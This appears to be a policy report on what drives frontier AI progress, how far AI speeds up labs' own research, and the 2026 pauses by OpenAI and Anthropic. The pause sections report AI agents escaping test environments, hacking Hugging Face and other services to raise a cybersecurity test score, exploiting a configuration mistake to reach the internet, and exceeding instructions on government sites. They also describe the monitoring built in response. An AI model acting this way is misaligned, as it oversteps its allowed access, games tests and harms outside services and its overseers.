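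Ord argues that scaling up reinforcement learning will soon become too expensive to sustain this progress. On OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score on a maths contest from about 33% to 66%, while 100 times as much compute at answer time raised it from about 20% to 80%. Matching the second gain with reinforcement learning alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. The early increases were cheap because developers had been using very little reinforcement learning. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the whole training run cost 5.5 times as much. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from scaling up reinforcement learning.

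Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord estimated slopes from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also change the slope. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improves more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as one common method. Ord is probably right that developers can't repeat the early increases cheaply, but his 10,000× figure describes OpenAI's methods of 2024 and early 2025 and is little evidence of a limit on the technique.

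### More computation when the model answers

A reasoning model can spend more compute on a question by writing a longer chain of thought. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Ho and Berg used a plot of earlier GPT models' benchmark scores against their pretraining compute to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a set of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much, although o1 probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o. Across benchmarks and model pairs, their central estimate was about 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed practically no gain.

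To separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking, Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. They found that the two factors contributed about equally. Ord, using the same data, concludes that longer thinking contributed more. They may differ partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers two to three times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's even with extended thinking off, so the half that Ho and Berg attribute to training includes some extra thinking. The split may also be different for o1, which another company made.

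More recent tests show how much a model's apparent ability depends on its token budget. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents up to 10 million tokens for each software task instead of 1 million, performance rose by about 25%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. About 8% of its cybersecurity tasks were solved only when agents had at least 10 million tokens. Newer models gained more from bigger budgets than older ones, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code, and barely helped on a medical benchmark.

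A developer can therefore improve what an existing model does without training anything, as long as someone pays for the computation. This cost falls quickly. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. An ability that only a well-funded laboratory can afford at first may be affordable for ordinary users a year or two later.

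### Better tools around the model

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that passes the model instructions, runs its commands and shows it the results. Better use of a model can greatly improve its performance. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, with little effort to bring out its abilities, and 62.2% with much more effort. This result covers only one model on one benchmark, and factors other than the scaffold may explain part of the gap.

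More elaborate scaffolding software doesn't always help. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex with the same models in METR's own scaffolds, one of which is little more than a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Neither commercial tool produced a longer time horizon. On tasks like METR's, improving a good scaffold therefore seems to add little, although replacing a bad one can reveal abilities the model already had.

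### How smooth gains can look like jumps

Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent must get every one right. If the agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *p*^20.

| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 90% to 99% turns an agent that nearly always fails a multi-step task into one that usually succeeds. If the error rate halves every six months, this change takes about 20 months. A three-month delay when success is rising fastest would leave the success rate about 13 percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. Success on longer tasks comes later, because an agent with 99% accuracy per step still fails a 100-step task almost two times in three. Real agents can also notice and repair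 mistakes, so their success may rise earlier than this calculation suggests.

*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports tests of 19 models on reasoning problems with several steps. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 FLOP scored near zero on the final answer, and scores rose sharply above that level. A simple trend fitted to the weaker models predicted the accuracy of the five best models at every step except the last, which in one set of problems was plain division. The researchers suggest that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps, since large models are unlikely to have suddenly learned division.

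### The dispute over sudden abilities

Some researchers doubt that all jumps are of this kind. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They tested whether performance stays at chance up to some scale and is well above chance beyond it. They argued that researchers could not predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models, so further scaling might produce more of them.

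Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might be an artifact of how tests are scored. If a test gives credit only for an exactly correct answer, a model that improves steadily still scores zero until it is nearly perfect. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with an example in which accuracy jumps while the probability the model gives each correct token rises smoothly.

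*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested whether smooth metrics remove the jump on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and a smooth score for prediction error all stayed flat until the pretraining loss fell below a certain value, then improved, so the turning point remained. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews another explanation from some critics, that many apparently new abilities may come from a single one, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

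The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without. A smooth average over many runs can then hide an abrupt change in each run.

Reinforcement learning raises the same issue. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two video games. They could not reliably extrapolate the average game score, but an Elo rating, which ranks agents by how often each outscores the others, rose steadily enough to predict results at up to 100 times the compute. In one game, the best model size did not always grow with compute. They doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment.

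Both sides were partly right, but a smooth metric gives useful warning only if someone knows what to measure. In the Korean study, the researchers had to know the intermediate steps before they could forecast them. Loss thresholds are similarly limited, because developers can predict when a model will reach a given loss but learn which loss brings a given ability only after a model has reached it. An attacker who needs a working exploit cares about the exact-match score, even if the underlying probabilities improved smoothly.

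### From small models to frontier models

The smooth loss curve is the result most likely to hold at the frontier, because researchers have tested it over the widest range. Zheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, also checked its fitted laws against larger runs. Forecasts for reinforcement learning have a shorter record. The longest forecast by Khatri and colleagues reached about 2.8 times the compute used to fit the curve, and the hundredfold forecasts were for small networks playing games.

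The particular multiples are much less likely to hold at the frontier. GPT-4o's pretraining took roughly 10^25 FLOP, a million times as much as the largest run in the data experiment. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so they probably gain more from filtering than large ones do. They also gain less from improvements that only help at scale. Both effects would exaggerate the importance of data relative to model design, so the gap at the frontier is probably smaller than 12.0 to 3.7.

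Khatri and colleagues found that some training recipes that led at small compute budgets fell behind at large ones. Small experiments alone are therefore not a reliable way for developers to find the next big improvement, or for outside regulators to foresee it.

### Which drivers a rule could reach

The drivers that need a lot of hardware are the easiest to regulate. The chips for a large pretraining run are expensive and hard to hide. Heavy reinforcement learning and long answers also run in data centres, so a limit on chips would affect them, but a rule that counts only training compute could easily miss them. Reinforcement learning for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues, and generating longer answers adds nothing to the training total.

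Ideas, data and tools are much harder to control. The precision fix that raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% takes one sentence to explain. Datasets and scaffolds are files that anyone can copy, and a small team can improve them on ordinary hardware.

A rough calculation can estimate how much progress would continue during a freeze on training compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite figures showing that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1× a year. The calculation assumes that a tenfold gain in efficiency is worth as much as ten times the compute, and that efficiency would keep improving at its old rate during the freeze.

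| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Share of progress that continues |
|---|---|
| 2× | 33% |
| 10× | 62% |
| 50× | 73% |

Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to think these shares are too high. If the biggest improvements help only as compute grows, freezing compute would also stop much of the efficiency gain. It would make new improvements of this kind harder to find, too, because they look unimpressive in small tests. On the other hand, Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. A freeze would therefore slow progress substantially but probably not stop it, and developers would have a strong reason to put more effort into data, post-training and tools.

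## Company records: how much AI speeds up work on its successors

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which a model speeds up research, so its successor arrives sooner and can speed up research further. People can still set the goals and check the results. The strength of the loop depends on how much of the work models can do and how much the remaining work delays the rest. The companies' own records of this speedup measure very different things.

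### Which research tasks models take over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, uses a taxonomy from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. In January, OpenAI's coding agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were writing more of it and doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but very little high-level planning. Attendance fell at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

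By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. According to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the value of their use at list prices has recently doubled about once a month. Both figures measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total. The number of experiments per active experimenter comes closer to measuring output. It reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown, which may explain some of the increase.

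Models are getting better at research judgement too. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* compares the next steps that models and people chose in research sessions. The best model's choice was better than the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on eight open-ended AI research tasks. To separate judgement from coding skill, the model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

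Both tests start from a problem someone has already chosen. It is harder to test whether a model can decide which problems are worth months of work and thousands of chips, and at OpenAI people still make those decisions.

### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast progress

If coding takes half of a team's time and agents make it ten times as fast, the team works only 1.8 times as fast overall, because the other half of its work takes as long as before. Even instant coding would only double the team's speed. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. At Anthropic, Claude already writes more than 90% of the code, according to The Decoder, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck.

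Experiments also need chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula from economics to show how much this matters:

pace of research = labour^½ × experiment compute^½

Under this formula, if researchers become four times as fast but get no more chips for experiments, the pace of research only doubles. AI progress comes both from better methods and from developers training on more compute every year. If the two had been contributing equally, doubling the pace of research would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

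Cotra, who works at METR, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the pace of overall progress without faster growth in training compute. Methods would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast, which would require researchers to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

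Answers from OpenAI's researchers imply a much lower number. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents. In Cotra's formula, those answers correspond to agents multiplying the team's labour by about 1.4 and 1.7 respectively. The question was hypothetical, and some respondents may have imagined falling back on weaker agents rather than none. Still, the gap between 1.7 and 12 is far too wide to treat either number as established.

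With better judgement, a shortage of chips could limit the loop less than it seems to. If the TasteVal result held in a company's real research, the improvement would have the same effect as 2.3 times as many chips, and the formula implies a pace about 1.5 times as fast. The evidence for this is weak, because the result comes from only eight test tasks.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment, studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified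 tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the real figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models' scores alone would fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace, but that the scores of unreleased internal models rule out this explanation.

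When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thinks that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the original, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. AI would be doing this without yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, where researchers described only "signs of life".

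In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli credits part of the gain to extra compute for experiments, which a company has a strong incentive to provide because faster researchers have more ideas to test. On this account, AI multiplies the pace of progress by less than 1.33. The dispute is partly about how to assign credit, since the company would be adding chips because AI had made them more useful. But it matters for policy because, if Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute would remove much of the speed-up even if researchers kept their best models.

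Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the public has to take that largely on trust. METR took no payment and had unusually good access, so its judgement deserves more weight than the public data alone would justify, though it covers only one company and mainly tasks with clear answers.

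### Why the companies' figures disagree

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. EconoTimes reported OpenAI's November figures on the share of tasks that agents completed without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

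Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Pace of Anthropic's benchmark gains, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times |
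| Share of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led in August | 26% |
| Anthropic staff's informal estimate of their own speed-up | About 12 times |
| Share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents finished alone in October | 46% |
| Change in the pace of Google DeepMind's capability index | None significant |
| Opus 5.5's efficiency with experimental compute, compared with the best human expert | 2.3 times |

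Most of these numbers measure different quantities, so they can't contradict one another. The share of work that Claude leads, for example, doesn't directly measure how much faster staff work. If that work once took 26% of staff time and now takes none, staff would get through everything 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because supervision takes time, or larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. OpenAI's average combines tasks with very different success rates. Working alone, its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March may not be due to better agents alone.

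If research gets harder every year, AI help may be what keeps the pace from falling, so Google's steady index does not show that AI contributes little. This could reconcile the October report with a later interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). But the emphasis clearly changed between the two, since the October report attributed the above-trend score of Gemini 4 Argon, a recent Google model, to more compute and organisational investment.

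AI grading is another source of error. Anthropic's 26% depends on ratings from its own models, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded. A model may miss the same flaws when grading research as when doing it.

People are not reliable raters either. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools were speeding them up. Those tools are long out of date, but the trial is a good reason to distrust self-reports. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview roughly quadrupled their output, according to gentic.news. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks the company to publish the question and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had similar complaints about the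 staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

Companies also have reasons to both overstate and understate their figures. A large speed-up impresses investors, but it can trigger a company's own safety rules and invite regulation. In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

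The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has doubled the speed of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

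### Delays inside the loop

A rule that delays only a model's release still lets the company use the model to develop its successor. To estimate what a delay to internal use would achieve, policymakers need to know how much faster research goes with the new model than with the previous one. METR's factor of 1.7 compares progress with AI to progress without it, so it does not measure that difference.

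METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that comes closer. Researchers randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment avoids the problem with self-reports, but one task can't represent all of AI research.

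If research as a whole became 1.8 times as fast, keeping the new model from researchers for three months would delay its successor by 1.3 months. But in Cotra's formula, a 1.8-fold gain in labour makes research only about a third faster, which reduces the delay to three weeks.

A single setback of three weeks is small, but a research lag would cause one in every generation. A research lag is a rule that new models must wait before anyone uses them for AI research, and it relies on these setbacks adding up. Suppose each model makes research a third faster than the last, and the research for each generation would take twelve months at the original pace. Without the rule, a developer finishes the research for four generations in a little under 25 months, and the fourth takes less than four months. If researchers must wait three months before using each new model, the developer finishes three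 months later. By then, that is most of the time a generation takes. If research gets harder with each generation, the lost time still adds up, but it is a smaller part of a generation.

Developers can recover some of the loss by moving their chips to other work. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its unreleased Astra model to more secure research environments because of its possible hacking ability. Over the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A rule that restricts one model therefore leaves most of a company's research compute in use, and some of that work may still improve the next model.

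## Cases in which developers held back their own models

Developers have held back models since at least 2019. Until the summer of 2026, nearly all the delays they announced were to releases, and their staff could still use the models and work on successors. OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed training as well, though only for weeks at a time.

### GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. In the meantime it worked with outside researchers on detecting machine-written text, and it looked for signs of misuse but found no strong evidence of it.

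In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full-size GPT-2, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of it, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. That same month, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a model more than five times as large. OpenAI also continued its own research, and in May 2020 it described GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

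OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent those seven months testing the model and training it further, with help from more than 50 outside experts. By OpenAI's own measure, this made the model 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content. Forecasters whom OpenAI consulted thought that a release six months later would speed up competition between developers less, but OpenAI did not delay it further.

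That competition had already begun in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT with a weaker model. Google announced a rival chatbot the following February. Anthropic had trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then released it on the same day as GPT-4. It is hard to say how much of GPT-4's seven months was a delay, since any model needs some testing and post-training before release.

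In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but its own staff kept using the model. Selected companies and open-source maintainers got early access to repair flaws in their software, while the public waited until June for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to its customers in late April, so the restriction gave defenders a head start only on hacking tasks that rivals' public models could not yet do.

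### OpenAI's pauses in July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Axios reported that the models were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) counts at least three escapes by OpenAI's test agents in three weeks, all while the company had deliberately lowered the agents' safeguards.

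OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, as it disclosed on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

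Tests of an unreleased model, Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, gave OpenAI a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

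OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Much of that work was still paused on 18 August, when the company was moving safety and alignment research to the new, more secure environments first. Altman said that OpenAI needed "a little longer" to release the model safely, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, which was within five weeks of the pause.

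OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and set no date for it to start. The company wanted to use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. This was the August measure most likely to delay a new generation, because reinforcement learning has produced much of the recent progress. The chip figures for August showed that OpenAI moved most of the computing capacity freed by the Astra restrictions to other models.

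The company used the time to isolate research work from the internet and other internal systems, and to extend its monitoring, which had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. Under the new system, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. If those find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff get an urgent alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

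Monitoring could slow OpenAI's research for longer than the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers. If OpenAI had to monitor all its research and got no extra chips, it could do only 83% as much research on the chips it has. A year of research would then take about five weeks longer under Cotra's formula, in which research depends equally on labour and compute. The actual delay is probably shorter, since OpenAI does not monitor everything and can buy more chips.

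Rivals did not join the pause. Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic had recently admitted that its own models had breached outside systems during testing, which weakened that defence. The company was using its unreleased Model 2 heavily that month, and it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

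Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the Astra slowdown possibly the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview for the same reason four months earlier. Unlike Anthropic's restrictions, OpenAI's in August extended to training and internal research.

### The 11-day halt in September

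OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, halting reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models until 1 October. An internal research model had exploited a configuration mistake to briefly gain limited internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

Accounts disagree about when that happened. KSL gives the date as 2 September, while others give 20 September, the day the halt began. The date matters for judging how well OpenAI responds to warnings, because the company stopped at once if the later date is right but carried on for more than two weeks if the earlier one is.

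OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing other incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. The halt depended on a condition rather than a set date, but OpenAI itself decided when it had met that condition.

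During the halt, the company tightened its security controls, barred internet access for frontier training, and began searching its research systems for ways a model could escape. On 22 October, three weeks after work resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. The eleven-day halt had been long enough to fix the known problem but not to secure the systems. The August pause had not prevented the September incident either, though OpenAI was still moving work to its more secure environments when that pause ended.

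Earlier in September, Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with its rivals, according to Siddiqui, but OpenAI ended up stopping alone. The company later said that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese news story based on TechCrunch's coverage. Anthropic released another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, in October.

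### Anthropic's steps of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay comes before the model exists, although Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes it as holding off the model's release.

Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to better protect its model weights and to improve its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

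Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to safety and security. It had already moved dozens from the same teams in recent months, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). The transfers could slow capability research for longer than the six weeks. For example, if the transferred employees made up a tenth of the labour in capability research, Cotra's formula implies that this research would run about 5% slower while they were away.

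Anthropic has also set up highly restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The number of fixes is a poor measure of how much safer the model weights are, because one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of minor ones.

Smaller-scale research needs far fewer chips than the January run, so most of it can continue during the wait. Amodei expects this research to make up for some, "but far from all", of the delay. That seems plausible, since the run can use better data and methods developed in the meantime.

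Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for capability research, much less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law. If a new model makes research 1.8 times as fast, as in METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5, a 14-day wait delays its successor by about six days. If research as a whole becomes only a third faster, the delay is less than four days. It could be close to zero if Anthropic would have spent those two weeks testing the model anyway. The rule still sets a fixed period for finding problems before a model can affect its successor, much longer than the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

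Amodei disclosed two other delays in the same essay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse, and it had limited internal use of one model while it did more testing. Only the limit on internal use could have slowed Anthropic's research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for acting alone because rivals copy responsible practices to attract staff and customers. Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for shared safety standards. According to 凤凰网, they argued that such standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind, and cited the September halt as OpenAI's own example. This partly supports Amodei's theory, but a company gives up much less by agreeing that the industry should slow down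 than by delaying its next training run.

### Delays caused by weak performance or infrastructure

Developers often miss their own deadlines for reasons unrelated to safety. In December 2023 The Information reported that Google had postponed launch events for Gemini because the model did not handle some non-English questions reliably. Google still announced the model that month but did not release its largest version, Gemini Ultra, until February 2024. The company also cited safety checks for Ultra's later release, so outsiders can't fully separate the causes.

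Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, while the model was still training. In May, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed the release to the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta did not release Behemoth that year. The company's smaller Llama 4 models were already available, and its rivals released new flagship models in the meantime.

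Elon Musk had promised xAI's Grok 3 by the end of 2024. The company was still expanding the data centre where it trained the model, and Musk announced the end of pretraining only in early January. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, after OpenAI had released o1.

These delays were at least as long as most of the safety pauses of 2026. A schedule can easily slip by six weeks without anyone deciding to slow down, so a late model is not evidence of caution. A company with a disappointing model also has a reason to present its delay as a safety measure. OpenAI's pauses are more credible in this respect because the company disclosed embarrassing incidents along with them and its next model turned out to be strong.

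Weak performance can also delay a capability more than a restriction on release does. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview while its release was restricted, but Meta's staff could not use the model Meta had hoped to build, because it did not exist.

### How safety frameworks are meant to trigger a pause

A company's safety framework sets capability thresholds and lists the safeguards that each one requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of release. At Critical, it must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model, so any work without those safeguards has to wait.

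The Astra case shows how much discretion such a promise leaves the developer. OpenAI acted before it was sure that the model was Critical, which is the cautious way to apply a threshold when tests are uncertain. But it paused only the work that fell short of its new security requirements, and other Astra training continued. OpenAI also doesn't need anyone outside the company to agree to its decisions about safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

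Thresholds explain only some of the pauses. The two-week stop to reinforcement learning followed an incident that did not involve Astra, and the September halt followed another security failure. Anthropic's November delay was not a response to any particular incident. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in August, writing that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. A capability test may be a poor trigger for a pause if the immediate danger is that the model is poorly monitored.

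Developers can also change their promises. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised a delay only if it considered itself the leader in AI and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. OpenAI's framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Both provisions are understandable for companies that fear losing ground to a less careful rival, but they weaken the promises when competition is fiercest and a pause would put a company at the greatest disadvantage.

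Independent reviewers have rated the frameworks poorly. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria for good risk management, with scores ranging from 8% to 35%. The same month, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave no company higher than a D for its plans to keep control of very advanced AI. Both ratings are based mainly on what companies have published, and they predate the pauses of 2026. OpenAI has since acted better than a low score might have suggested, but the complaint that it can decide for itself when to stop and when to resume still applies.

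### How much later the next jump comes

The frontier has recently advanced by 14 to 19 ECI points a year, so the pauses of 2026 held it back by very few points, even if developers made up none of the lost time.

| Step | Time lost at most | Equivalent in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement learning | 14 days | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| OpenAI's September halt | 11 days | 0.4 to 0.6 |
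| Anthropic's pretraining delay, if it lasts six weeks | 42 days | 1.6 to 2.2 |
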